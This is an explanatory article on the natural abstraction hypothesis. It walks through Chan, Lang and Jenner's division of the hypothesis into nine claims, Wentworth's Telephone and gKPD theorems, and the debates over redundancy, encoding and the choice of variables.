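# Chan, Lang and Jenner's review of the natural abstraction hypothesis

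## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis claim, and what would count against it?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the idea that many different minds, human and artificial, come to describe the world with the same high-level concepts, because the world makes some concepts far more useful than others. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want), developed it over several years in informal posts on the forum LessWrong. On 16 March 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of that work, *Natural Abstractions*. Jenner wrote most of the text and divided the hypothesis into separate claims. Lang and Chan each turned one of Wentworth's proof sketches into a formal proof, and Chan also wrote most of the survey of related research. The three checked their understanding with Wentworth in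 person and showed him a draft, but they warn that they may still have misread him in places.

Chan, Lang and Jenner use "abstraction" to mean a summary of a system that discards most of its detail and keeps what is useful for certain predictions. Their example, extended from one of Wentworth's, is a computer running a program. At the lowest level, far too many electrons move through the chips to follow. An engineer can ignore nearly all of that detail, track only the voltages at various points, and still predict what the machine will do almost as well. She can then ignore the exact voltages too and treat the chip as an idealised logic circuit. An abstraction leaks when a discarded detail turns out to matter, but this is rare with a good abstraction.

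Different minds might settle on the same summary because only some information about a thing reaches them in a form they can use. When a mouse flees from a cat, for example, noise washes out the effects of each moving hair long before the mouse could use them, but the cat's position and direction have lasting effects. The mouse has to track those to survive, and almost any other creature dealing with the cat has to track them too, whatever its aims. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP, Wentworth added an argument from how babies learn words. A baby learns what "apple" means from one or two examples, although by his rough count there are 2 to the power of 2 to the power of a million ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and everything else. Finding the right one by brute force would take about 2 to the power of a million examples, so babies must start with some notion of which groupings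 deserve a word. This is good evidence that humans share such a notion, but weaker evidence that the world supplies it, since it could also come from the brain design that babies share.

The mathematical side of the hypothesis uses four ideas: entropy, mutual information, conditional independence and latent variables. The entropy of a variable, H(X), measures in bits how uncertain its value is. As Harwood explains in *Condensation* (2026), it is close to the average length of the shortest code that records the value, so a variable with low entropy compresses well. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. A fair coin toss shares one bit with a photograph of the result and none with a separate toss. In a rotating metal gear, the motion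 of the atoms in one patch carries information about the motion in another, because the patches turn together. But someone who already knows the gear's angular velocity learns almost nothing more about the second patch by looking at the first, and this is what it means for the patches to be conditionally independent given the angular velocity. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations, such as the angular velocity for someone who can see only the patches.

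### The nine claims

Chan, Lang and Jenner distinguish two ideas in Wentworth's work that readers tend to conflate. The Universality Hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, which are called natural abstractions. The Redundant Information Hypothesis is that the right way to describe natural abstractions mathematically is as functions of redundant or conserved information. Information is redundant if one can recover it from many separate parts of a system. Either hypothesis could hold without the other, since minds might converge for reasons unrelated to redundancy. The reviewers divide the two hypotheses into eight claims and add a ninth, numbered 0, that underlies them.

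Claim 0 is that our universe abstracts well, meaning that small summaries of large systems exist and are useful. Chan, Lang and Jenner call some version of this uncontentious. Anyone who designs a chip without tracking its electrons relies on it. The claim would be false if predicting whether a gear will turn required knowing the state of nearly every atom in it.

Claim 1a is that most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. One observer of the gear may track its angular velocity, another its mass or temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom inside it. The rival view is that each mind discards different information, with no shared pattern. The claim is moderately bold, since some overlap would be expected anyway. No mind has room for everything, and some details are useless to everyone. It would count against the claim if researchers kept finding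 that each new capable system they examined tracked useful facts about gears that none of the others did.

Claim 1b, that the abstractions in use form a roughly discrete set, is far more consequential. Write ω for the gear's angular velocity and T for its temperature. A mind could track neither and keep only the mixture ω^α · T^β, for some numbers α and β. Varying α and β gives a continuous family of possible concepts, each preserving slightly different information, and claim 1a allows minds to use concepts from anywhere in that family. If 1b is right, minds use ω and T rather than arbitrary mixtures. The review allows for some blur, because different values and surroundings may favour slightly different versions of a concept, so long as neighbouring concepts remain distinct. A batch of neural networks that had each settled on its own exponents would refute the claim. A test would have to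 examine how the networks store information as well as how much they have, because a mind that keeps ω·T and ω/T can calculate ω and T from them, so it has lost no information even though neither quantity it stores is a natural one.

Two minds could draw on the same discrete set of abstractions and still share very few concepts. Under Claim 1c, which is meant to rule this out, general-purpose systems, such as humans or a future AI of comparable breadth, can in principle learn all the natural abstractions. For example, someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but acquires one from very few examples. The claim is bold because it covers minds that nobody has built yet. It would count against the claim if an AI had a concept that clearly helped with prediction but that people failed to grasp after ample exposure and teaching. Chan, Lang and Jenner allow an exception for larger systems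 that track things in more detail than a human brain can handle. This exception makes the claim harder to refute, because people may be unable to tell whether a concept is alien or just too detailed for them.

Claim 1d says that humans and machine-learning models are among the systems that use natural abstractions. It is currently the easiest of the nine claims to check, since researchers can look inside the models. As early support, the review mentions representations of trees in image-generating networks and of human chess concepts in the game-playing program AlphaZero. Models that predicted gears well with no internal trace of angular velocity would be evidence against the claim, but a single odd human concept would not. Wentworth told AXRP that people can form concepts that don't match natural abstractions. One sign of this, he said, is that people get confused whenever they use a shared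 word with one another, because no two of them have quite the same concept. He did not think "fish" failed this test when it included whales, since a whale sits at the edge of the fish cluster and also in the mammal cluster, and a concept can have a well-defined centre without a sharp border.

Claim 2a, which concerns mathematics rather than minds, is that every natural abstraction is a function of redundant information. For example, the angular velocity ω of the gear can be calculated from any small patch by averaging the velocity of its atoms and dividing by the distance to the axis. The velocity of a single atom is not redundant, because no faraway patch contains it. The converse of 2a does not hold, because the mixture ω^α · T^β is also a function of redundant information, so 2a cannot replace 1b. A counterexample to 2a would be a concept that everybody uses but nobody could read off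 from several parts of a system. A reader of the review proposed the number three. She had a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on her floor, and none of these objects contains any information about there being three of them. Wentworth had already conceded to AXRP that his framework does not handle mathematical concepts such as groups and fields, which he regards as clearly natural. Claim 2a therefore has known exceptions as a claim about all concepts, though it may still hold for physical ones.

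Claim 2b gives exact definitions of redundancy, and Wentworth told the reviewers that he was less confident of it than of most of the other claims. One definition uses resampling. We pick an atom of the gear, discard its velocity, and draw a new one at random that is consistent with all the other atoms. After many repetitions the original velocities are lost but the rotation remains, so the rotation was redundant. (Redrawing several atoms at a time would isolate what is present in many places, not just in two.) The other definition uses the minimal latent, the smallest variable that, once known, makes the parts of a system independent of one another. No laboratory observation bears directly on 2b. It would fail if the definitions picked out quantities that nobody would recognise as concepts, or missed concepts that everybody uses. The proofs connecting the two definitions were still sketches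 in 2023.

Claim 2c is that most information in our universe is not redundant. If nearly all of it were, claim 2a would be empty. Claim 2c is safe for everyday objects. Wentworth observes that six numbers fix the position of a water bottle containing roughly a mole of particles (6 × 10^23). Measurements showing that most of an ordinary object's microscopic detail could be read off from elsewhere would refute the claim.

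Claim 2d explains why. Interactions are local, so information has to pass through many layers to travel far. Each layer adds noise, and chaos speeds up the loss. Wentworth's example is a billiard table on which every collision roughly doubles the error in a ball's angle. An error of one nanometre that doubled each time would exceed the width of a ball after about 26 collisions. Information that reaches many distant places must therefore have passed through each layer almost uncorrupted. Most physicists would accept that these mechanisms exist, but the claim that they are the main cause is bolder. It would count against that claim if detailed information commonly survived long journeys through noisy surroundings with nothing to conserve or copy it.

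Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. Convergence says that a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same abstractions, human-compatibility says that these are mostly the ones people use, and abstractability says that they consist of information relevant far away. Convergence covers the reviewers' claims 1a, 1b and 1c, human-compatibility is the human half of 1d, and abstractability falls mostly under 2d. The reviewers' finer list explicitly includes discreteness, which Wentworth's usual summary leaves out. It also includes a separate claim about machine-learning models, on which any use of the hypothesis in alignment depends. One of the three reviewers later thought the main benefit of the list was that readers could see which claims are obviously true and which are daring.

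### Which minds, and how many of them?

All of part 1 depends on the words "most" and "cognitive systems". A commenter on the review objected that neither had a clear meaning. If "cognitive systems" covers animal brains and artificial neural networks, he wrote, the reviewers should just name those. And whenever he found two systems that did not share a concept they should, a defender could reply that the hypothesis was only about most systems. Another reader answered that the relevant class is the observers who get redundant information in a similar way, but that comes close to making the hypothesis true by definition.

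Wentworth's working answer, according to the review, was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", meaning systems of many interacting parts shaped by small successive improvements, as evolution shapes animals and gradient descent shapes neural networks. This excludes a giant table of memorised responses and any design found by exhaustive search. However, it doesn't specify what "most" means, and it includes many simple minds, such as a honeybee's. Wentworth acknowledged the gap on AXRP, saying that his mathematics did not yet address which agents the hypothesis covers.

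He had used nearly the same words before the review appeared, in a reply to Charlie Steiner. In his *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, Steiner (2022) raised two doubts. One was that there are too many natural abstractions. People can model the world in several similarly powerful ways, especially when modelling humans and their values, so an AI might pick a workable concept of "human values" that differs from ours. The reviewers read this as a challenge to 1b.

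The other doubt, which they attach to 1c, is that training may settle on whichever solution it finds first. In *Take 5* Steiner points to what machine-learning researchers call gradient starvation. Once a network has found one way to solve a problem, a second way earns it no higher score, so training stops searching for one. Which way it finds depends heavily on where training started. If it is pushed to explore more, the network may forget the old method when it finds a better one. Steiner suspects that the concepts no mind can do without are ones like "discrete object", which are far more basic than "human values". Wentworth replied that a natural abstraction has to be more than useful, because local search cannot reach every useful structure, but it need not be indispensable. This definition accounts for Steiner's mechanism but leaves open Steiner's question of whether separate local searches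 end in the same place.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* offers another solution by treating naturalness as a matter of degree. A concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learning algorithms favour it, and AI systems will use the most natural concept in any cluster. For human values, the author guesses, that concept is a minimal model of what the acceptable versions have in common. A commenter pointed out that the AI would then learn something other than the values people want it to pursue. The author answered that the minimal model would be a safe target, but gave no argument for this. Ranking concepts by degree also gives up part of 1b, since a smooth scale of naturalness is not a discrete set.

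### "Abstractions are not Natural"

*Abstractions are not Natural* (November 2024) is the fullest attempt to specify what would refute the hypothesis. It starts from two systems that do not share their abstractions and asks when a defender of the hypothesis would concede. If one system sees through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one, and only the first has a concept of blue, a defender will attribute the difference to the cameras. A man from North Sentinel Island, whose people live apart from the modern world, has no concept of a laptop, and the defender will attribute this to his surroundings. A tarantula that attended lectures on Bulgarian history would still have no concept of Bulgaria, because its brain is too small.

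The essay illustrates the last two excuses with a toy world of six by six pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor and flips colours, and after a million steps scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white one in the bottom half. A program with no limit on its length can learn a separate rule for each of the 36 squares, while one that is penalised for length will learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". An otherwise identical player with a different goal, a white outer rim around a black four-by-four centre, will learn "rim" and "centre" instead. The essay concludes that defenders who excuse all these cases are left with convergence among systems that have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. That is uncomfortably close to what the essay calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", which holds that systems that are exactly alike will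 think alike.

Wentworth replied in the comments that systems need mostly the same environment to converge, but not the same senses. The more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. Humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but found concepts for both useful as their abilities grew. Wentworth rejected the essay's suggestion that different constraints and goals could excuse a failure to converge. He called such a failure "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis, provided that the goals and pressures reward fairly general abilities and the systems actually attain them. He expects narrower agents to pick different subsets of the natural abstractions, but still from a discrete set rather than a continuum, so evidence from weak minds as well as strong ones could count against claim 1b. He accepts that a mind could think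 in other ways, either by simulating everything at the quantum level, which would take exponentially more computation, or by using poor concepts and being wrong. But he thinks reasoning that is both efficient and correct uses the natural abstractions.

The pixel game is a weaker counterexample to the hypothesis than it first appears. If each pixel starts at random, independently of the others, no part of the board carries information about any other part, so nothing on it is redundant. A designer could reward any of 2^36 target patterns, about 69 billion, and nothing about the board favours one over another. Such a world fails claim 0, but Wentworth's hypothesis is about our world. One commenter made the related point that the halves and the rim exist only in the players' goals. He added that if both players shared a board, each would have to learn the other's regions to predict its moves.

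Wentworth's reply makes the hypothesis falsifiable, but the test depends on what counts as "general abilities". There has to be a way to establish that a system is generally capable without first checking whether it thinks in familiar concepts. Otherwise a defender can dismiss every counterexample as a narrow system. Performance across many unrelated tasks would be a fair independent measure, and current AI models make such a test possible in a way that bees and tarantulas do not. In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, a reader quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about alignment, on where a counterexample might be found. Yudkowsky would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects much larger differences in concepts that involve the thinker as well as the world, and doubts that an AI would have any notion of "easy to understand",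 because easiness is not in the environment.

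## Which parts had been proved, and what do the proofs show?

By March 2023, Wentworth's mathematics consisted of two fully proved theorems and a larger group of arguments about redundant information. Those arguments matter most to the hypothesis, but they existed only as sketches. Chan had written out the proof of the Telephone theorem, which describes what happens to information about a starting point as it passes along a chain of variables. Lang had written out the proof of the gKPD theorem, which connects short summaries of data to a simple family of probability distributions. All of this mathematics describes the environment rather than minds, so it cannot by itself show that minds converge.

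### The Telephone theorem

In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth compares physics to the children's game of Telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next and the final message usually has little to do with the original. His example is a thermometer some distance from a hot toaster. The toaster's heat has to cross every layer of air in between, and each layer corresponds to one player in the game.

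A sequence like this is a Markov chain, meaning that each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Someone who knows the state of the fifth layer of air learns nothing more about the sixth from the first four. The theorem also uses a sufficient statistic, which is a summary of some data that is as good as the full data for a given prediction. A summary f(Y) is a sufficient statistic for predicting X if P(X | Y) = P(X | f(Y)). *Sufficient statistic paradox* (2020) explains that the number of flips and the number of heads are enough to estimate a coin's bias, and the order of the results adds no information.

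*Natural Abstractions* gives the formal version of the theorem. Take any Markov chain X_0 → X_1 → X_2 → …, with variables that are either discrete or absolutely continuous (roughly, described by a probability density). Define

f_t(X_t) = P(X_0 | X_t).

Here f_t(X_t) is the full set of probabilities that an observer of X_t should assign to the possible values of the starting point X_0. It is a sufficient statistic for predicting X_0. As t grows, it converges in probability to a random variable f_∞, meaning that the chance of the two differing by more than any fixed amount shrinks to zero.

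The proof follows the mutual information between X_0 and X_t. It can never rise along the chain, because X_t has no access to the starting point except through the variables before it. It also cannot fall below zero. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must level off, provided it was finite to begin with. So for any small number ε there is a point in the chain after which the remaining loss is less than ε, however many further steps k one takes:

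I(X_0; X_t) − I(X_0; X_{t+k}) = I(X_0; X_t | X_{t+k}) < ε.

The middle expression measures how much information X_t adds about X_0 when X_{t+k} is already known. Since this is nearly zero, P(X_0 | X_t, X_{t+k}) is close to P(X_0 | X_{t+k}). P(X_0 | X_t, X_{t+k}) is also exactly equal to P(X_0 | X_t), because in a Markov chain X_{t+k} adds no information about X_0 once X_t is known. The two summaries, f_t(X_t) and f_{t+k}(X_{t+k}), must therefore nearly agree, and Chan's contribution was to make this approximation precise.

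Suppose a fair coin toss is stored as one bit, and each step flips the bit with probability 0.1. About 0.53 bits of information about the toss remain after one step, 0.08 after five, and 0.008 after ten. An observer who sees a 1 after one step should be 90% confident that the toss was a 1. That confidence should be about 66% after five steps and 55% after ten, so the summary is converging to 50% whatever the observer sees. If each step copies the bit exactly, the full bit remains forever and the summary never changes. If only the first step is noisy, 0.53 bits remain forever, so Wentworth's slogan that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost applies only to the later part of a chain.

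One reader of Wentworth's post noted that people who mishear something can ask again, so information can disappear from a conversation and come back. The theorem still holds, but only because each layer has to include everything through which the past can affect the future. In the reader's example, a layer includes the speaker's memory as well as the spoken words.

Another commenter called the mathematics nearly tautological, though he had not found the proof trivial. On his reading, the theorem shows that it is enough for an observer to keep the probabilities P(X_0 | X_t), and that the loss of information cannot go on forever. He suspected that Wentworth wanted a stronger result, one that would replace those probabilities with quantities such as the pressure of a gas or the length of a message, and he had no idea how to find such quantities in general. In Wentworth's example of a sealed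 box of gas, they are the energy, the volume and the number of molecules. These come from physics rather than from the theorem, which guarantees only that the probabilities settle down.

### Conserved information need not be small

Now suppose that the starting point is 1,000 fair coin tosses and every step copies all of them exactly. The theorem still holds. The mutual information stays at 1,000 bits, and the summary has converged from the first step. But that summary has to identify one of 2^1000 possible strings, so it takes 1,000 bits to write down. That is as many as the system itself contains, so nothing has been abstracted away.

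The reviewers' central point about the Telephone theorem is that it puts no limit on the size of what survives. Wentworth had sometimes written as though it did, citing it as showing that distant parts of a large system interact only through a fairly low-dimensional summary, one with relatively few numbers. In a later post he wrote that this claim about most physical systems was "now basically proven", but added that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. The reviewers replied that the claim was about dimension, so it had not been proved.

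Wentworth conceded this in the comments on the review. He wrote that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time" and had made too strong a claim. His intuitions from physics had led him to assume that perfectly conserved information would in practice be low-dimensional, and he now thought this was arguably false in general. The reviewers strongly agree that our universe has small summaries at large distances. They believe it because of examples like the box of gas, and the theorem adds little to that evidence.

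They also object to the phrase "deterministic constraints". Wentworth described the information that survives as carried by quantities that are exactly equal from one layer to the next. He wanted exact equality because equal quantities can be searched for by solving equations, whereas writing out how the patches of wood in one part of a chair depend on those in another takes an amount of space that grows exponentially with the number of patches. But the equality may never hold at any finite step.

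Wentworth's own example shows why. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, then throws the first away. They cut two more to match each of those, and so on, with an independent random error of typical size σ in every cut. The useful summary of each layer is the average length of its pieces. This average changes at every layer, so the probability that two successive averages are exactly equal is zero. But the changes shrink, because the errors of more and more pieces cancel out. After n layers, the average estimates the original length with a typical error of σ√(1 − 2^−n), which is about 0.71σ after one layer and never exceeds σ. Information about the original length therefore persists indefinitely, even though no exact constraint carries it. Wentworth gave this case its own section in the original post but left it out when he summarised the theorem in a later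 project update, and the reviewers guessed that many readers had missed it.

### Redundant information

Another drawback of the Telephone theorem is that its summary depends on which of many possible chains of layers one draws through the system. Wentworth's work on redundancy was meant to give a single definition that works for every chain.

That definition uses resampling, which redraws one part of a system at a time to fit the others, as with the gear's atoms. For variables X_1, …, X_N, call the original values X^0 and the eventual result of the redrawing X^∞. The amount of redundant information is the mutual information between the two:

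RedInfo(X^0) = MI(X^0; X^∞).

Wentworth's simplest case has two variables, a coin toss and a written record of it. Each round discards and redraws each variable in turn, based on the other. If the record is always right, the new value always matches the old one, so one bit of information survives forever. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each round has roughly a 20% chance of losing the original value, and after 100 rounds almost no information about it is left. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling and normally want the influence of the starting point to fade quickly, whereas Wentworth is interested in the information that persists.

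The definition has a gap when there are many imperfect copies. Suppose N people each measure a stick, with a typical error of σ, and resampling redraws the stick's length and then all the measurements. By Wentworth's calculation, the length drifts by about σ√(2T/N) over T rounds. With a million measurements, the drift is a negligible 0.014σ or so after 100 rounds, but about 14σ after 100 million. So whether the stick's length counts as redundant depends on whether the number of measurements or the number of rounds goes to infinity first. Wentworth wrote that he would mostly ignore such subtleties and hope that a mathematician would tidy them up. The reviewers add that it is unclear in what sense the process converges to X^∞.

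F(X^0) stands for everything that resampling conserves. The review sketches an argument that every summary from the Telephone theorem is a function of F, whichever chain one chooses. Each chain groups the variables into non-overlapping layers, and its limiting summary f_∞ can be worked out from any sufficiently distant layer. Resampling a single variable changes at most one layer, so f_∞ can still be worked out from the unchanged layers beyond it and stays the same. Since F contains everything that resampling leaves unchanged, it must contain f_∞. The reviewers are not certain that anyone can turn this sketch into a proof. One of the missing steps is to show that F does contain everything that resampling leaves unchanged.

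Wentworth had tried to prove a stronger result, that distant parts of a system are independent of one another once F is known. His argument relied on a separate theorem that resampling preserves locality, meaning that if each variable interacts directly with only a few neighbours before resampling, the same is true afterwards. He later told the reviewers that his proof sketch for the locality theorem was incorrect and that the theorem itself might be false. The reviewers' more limited argument about f_∞ does not depend on the locality theorem.

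Minimal latents are a different route to the same place. In symbols, the requirement that a variable Λ make the parts of a system independent is:

P(X_1, …, X_N | Λ) = P(X_1 | Λ) · … · P(X_N | Λ).

Many variables do this, including a complete list of the parts. The minimal latent is the one whose information about the system is also present in every other such variable. Wentworth's example is a group of trees, where Λ is the general facts about trees that an observer could learn from some trees and apply to the rest.

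The argument that Λ contains only redundant information is short. With two trees, conditioning on the first makes them independent, since someone who already knows everything about the first tree can learn nothing more about it from the second. Because Λ is minimal, its information must be present in the first tree and, by the same reasoning, in the second. With N trees, conditioning on any N − 1 of them makes them all independent, so Λ's information must survive the loss of any single tree, and it will also survive resampling. The reviewers call this argument informal and want a more precise version.

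A more serious difficulty is that a minimal latent may not exist. Wentworth pointed out that one exists only if the parts become independent once all the perfectly redundant information is known. The coin with the unreliable record doesn't meet this condition. The toss and the record are related, but no information is present in both with certainty, so nothing small enough to be minimal can account for the relationship. Real objects are more like the unreliable record than the perfect one. Wentworth proposed a looser condition for infinite systems, under which any finite group of parts need only be approximately independent of all but finitely many others. He expected minimal latents to exist quite generally under that condition, but had no proof.

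Wentworth saw the agreement between his three approaches (information at a distance, redundancy and minimal latents) as part of his main mathematical evidence that they were on the right track. The reviewers called this agreement promising, but the arguments they summarise show only that redundant information contains the other two. Showing that all three were equivalent would be stronger evidence.

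### The gKPD theorem and the proof that failed

Even if an abstraction is small, everything it leaves out could be very complicated. Wentworth hoped to use a classical result of Koopman, Pitman and Darmois to show that it usually has a simple form.

The result concerns when a short summary of data is possible. To estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution, a statistician needs only two numbers, the sample's mean and variance, however many measurements there are. The classical theorem is that, for independent measurements of the same kind, a summary of fixed length exists only if the distribution belongs to the exponential family. This family includes the normal distribution but is, as *Sufficient statistic paradox* notes, quite a restricted class.

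In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth dropped the requirement that the measurements be independent. His version covers any large system of continuous variables in which each variable interacts directly with only a few neighbours. If a short list of D numbers summarises everything the variables X reveal about some parameters Θ, then the distribution has the form

P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp[U(Θ) · Σ g_i(X_i, neighbours)] · h(X) · (exceptions).

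Here Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to one, and h(X) does not depend on the parameters. Apart from the exceptions, the data and the parameters appear together only in the exponent, where a short list of numbers computed from the parameters is multiplied by a short list of sums over the data. If each variable has at most k others in its immediate neighbourhood, there are fewer than k²D exceptions, where D is the number of numbers in the summary. For a network wired like a circuit of simple logic gates, k is 6, so a summary of ten numbers allows fewer than 360 exceptions among perhaps millions of variables.

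Lang's proof left some regularity conditions to be clarified, and a comment on Wentworth's post shows why they matter. A single real number can encode any list of real numbers, so without some restriction on the encoding, every summary could count as one-dimensional and the theorem would be false. Wentworth's proof uses derivatives, so it presumably needs the summary to vary smoothly with the data.

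The connection to abstractions was more speculative than the theorem. Wentworth wanted to apply the theorem with the resampled system X^∞ as the data, the original system X^0 as the parameters, and the redundant information as the short summary. If that worked, anyone computing abstractions could store a few feature functions instead of an enormous table of probabilities. It required the redundant information to be low-dimensional and the resampled system to keep its local structure. Wentworth's 2022 update on his research plans mentioned a proof, but that proof depended on the locality theorem and failed when the locality theorem did. He told the reviewers that he now saw an 80% chance that the whole statement linking the theorem to abstractions was wrong.

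The other requirement had no proof either. The gKPD theorem assumes that a short summary exists and works out what follows, so it cannot supply the proof missing from the Telephone theorem.

### Which claims have a theorem behind them?

The results give some support to the claims that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information (2a) and that resampling or minimal latents define redundancy correctly (2b). Most of this support comes from the proof sketches. Of the two theorems with complete proofs, the Telephone theorem supplies one ingredient for 2a, and the gKPD theorem supports none of the nine claims now that its link to redundancy has failed. The Telephone theorem is also relevant to 2d, the claim that locality, noise and chaos are why most information is not redundant. It shows that any information that survives a long chain must eventually pass through each step almost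 intact. It does not show that noise destroys most of the other information, since the chain of 1,000 perfect copies satisfies the theorem without losing any.

That chain is also a small world where claim 2c is false, because most of its information is redundant. Since such worlds are mathematically possible, no theorem could establish 2c without assumptions about physics. The same applies to claim 0, that our universe abstracts well. The reviewers do not count this against Wentworth, who has said that the hypothesis is mainly an empirical claim.

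The gap is more troubling for the claims about minds (1a to 1d). Wentworth hoped eventually to prove what he calls a selection theorem, which would show that systems under a certain kind of pressure, such as evolution or training, end up using natural abstractions. Nobody had proved one for any version of the Universality Hypothesis. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) contains the nearest result since the review. It gives conditions that guarantee one agent's latent variables are functions of another's, provided the two already make the same predictions.

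Claim 1b, that the abstractions in use are roughly discrete, lacks even a formal definition. The mathematics treats all the redundant information in a system as a single block. For the gear, that block contains both the angular velocity and the temperature. They would be separate concepts only if the block were divided into those two quantities, but nothing in the definitions favors that division over one into two mixtures of them. The reviewers therefore advise readers to judge most of the nine claims mainly on examples and experiments, and not to treat the theorems as significant evidence for them.

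### How precise should the work have been?

The reviewers think that some of this confusion was avoidable. Wentworth's posts rely on intuition and examples, which they consider good for introducing an idea but not enough on their own. Vague claims are harder to criticize than precise ones, because a critic has to refute every version of the claim instead of finding a single counterexample. Precision also helps readers distinguish what has been proved from how it is interpreted. For example, the formal version of the Telephone theorem turned out to be true but much narrower than the usual summary of it.

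One possible defence is that one person can produce ideas while others check them. The reviewers accept that this can work, and mention the invention of the transistor. But both theorems had been public for about 18 months, and the reviewers were the first to formalise either of them. Wentworth had been hoping for a mathematician to come along, but none had. The reviewers conclude that researchers should not rely on others to formalise, explain or test their ideas unless the field reliably provides people to do it.

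Wentworth answered that formality is worth adding only when it is the right formality. He already believed the theory needed to handle approximations in finite systems, but he did not yet know how. Full proofs about infinite limits would have made the wrong statements rigorous, so he had sketched his arguments at the level of detail he expected to carry over. He also thought academic incentives push people to make their work defensible at the expense of finding out what is true. But he agreed with part of the criticism and said it is hard to be both precise and readable.

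Later events partly support Wentworth's position, since time spent perfecting the older results might well have been wasted. Within two months of the review, he proposed in *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) a possible replacement for the Telephone theorem, which he said had been his main foundation for the previous year and a half. *Natural Latents: The Math* later presented a framework that handles approximation well, and called this "a major piece missing previously". The failed link to the gKPD theorem supports the reviewers, though. Wentworth had publicly mentioned a proof of that link before he found that it did not work, and writing a proof out in full is the usual way to catch such an error.

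In his reply, Jenner said he had not realised from the posts that Wentworth regarded the results as provisional. He was sympathetic to waiting, and pointed out that the review's appendix recommends work on the conceptual problems over further formalisation. But he still favoured more precision than Wentworth did, even for someone who cared only about reaching the truth quickly. He argued that researchers can avoid obsessing over rigour, and that they also risk thinking about important problems for years without producing anything others can use. He also expected that most of the work would be turning the ideas into substantial statements about finite systems, whereas he had got the impression from Wentworth's writing that much of the theory was already done. Wentworth replied that Jenner's instincts might be better than his own, because the finite case had turned out to be harder than he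 expected when he wrote most of the posts.

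## What was missing from the theory, and has it been supplied?

Before the review, Wentworth had written that the core theory of natural abstractions was "80% nailed down". Chan, Lang and Jenner disagreed. They thought a core theory should explain how minds encode their abstractions, should not depend on how one divides a system into variables, and should apply at finite distances. In their view, Wentworth's theory met none of these requirements yet. Wentworth agreed about encoding and finite distances but thought physics already settled the choice of variables. His later work with David Lorell has made the most progress on finite distances.

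### Information that nobody can use

The theory measures how much information one variable carries about another, but not how hard that information is to extract. The reviewers' extreme example is a one-way permutation, a function f that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo, even though each output comes from exactly one input. The mutual information between X and f(X) is still H(X), the highest possible value, because f loses no information.

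Encoding matters because the Universality Hypothesis is supposed to mean that different minds have recognisably similar concepts that are easy to translate. An AI that stored the position of every tree in a scrambled form would have the same information as a forester, but the forester could not read it. The reviewers note that Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, states his version of the hypothesis in terms of the networks' circuits as well as the information they hold. They also mention a variant of information theory that accounts for limits on computation. Wentworth's results might carry over to it, though perhaps only after significant work. Wentworth agreed completely and said that encoding had been his main project for the past month.

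Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning for AI alignment, raised a broader objection. She argued that a theory claiming all minds learn the same abstractions has to examine learning itself, including how much data and computation each abstraction requires. She has informally conjectured that two agents of a certain kind, with similar information about the same universe, should eventually reach similar beliefs. But she pointed out that even this wouldn't be enough for natural abstractions, because agents can agree about the world and still organise their beliefs differently. She suspects that efficient learning requires an economical language for building complex beliefs out of simple ones. Wentworth's diagrams of which variables influence which are a candidate for that language, though she thinks the real one is probably somewhat different.

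### How to divide up a system

All of Wentworth's definitions start from a list of variables. Resampling redraws them one at a time, a minimal latent makes them independent, and the Telephone theorem arranges them in a chain. Changing the list can therefore change the abstractions. For example, adding a copy of every variable makes all the information in the system redundant, while merging all the variables into one leaves no redundant information.

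The reviewers give a less artificial example, with two particles on a line, either both to the left of zero or both to the right. Each particle's position shows which side they are on, so the side is redundant information. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre of mass shows the side, so the side is no longer redundant.

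We can put numbers on a similar case. Let X and Y be jointly normal variables, each with variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.9. They share

I(X; Y) = −½ log₂(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 1.2 bits.

The same system can be described by X + Y and X − Y without losing information, since X and Y can be recovered from them. The covariance of the sum and difference is Var(X) − Var(Y) = 0, and because the variables are jointly normal, this means the sum and difference are independent and share 0 bits. They therefore need no latent variable, whereas any latent variable that makes X and Y independent has to carry at least 1.2 bits about X and Y.

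Wentworth replied that the local structure of our universe strongly favours one way of dividing it into variables. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five widely separated patches of space, because an agent's senses do not mix the patches that way. We can still choose how to describe each patch, but that choice does not affect how much information one patch carries about another. For the resampling definition, he suggested redrawing small groups of variables together, so that two tightly linked neighbours would not count as redundant on their own.

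A physicist who commented on the review had met the same problem in quantum mechanics. The physicist works on defining the branches of a wavefunction, roughly the separate classical histories that a quantum state contains, by looking for variables recorded in many separate regions of space. The branches found this way again depend on the choice of variables. Several researchers in that field base the choice on spatial locality. They require the branches to stay the same under any operation within a single patch of space, but not under operations that mix patches.

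Jenner was not persuaded. He thought it entirely reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, although this mixes variables from everywhere in the system. He also pointed out that many small local changes, applied to overlapping neighbourhoods, can add up to a change that involves very many variables.

Locality is a good reason to keep distant regions separate, but it doesn't determine how large each region should be. Even for the gear, whether the angular velocity is redundant depends on the size of the patches. A patch of a million atoms is enough to estimate the angular velocity fairly well, but the velocity of one atom gives almost no information about it, because the atom's thermal motion is much larger than its motion from the rotation.

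### A gear seen from another galaxy

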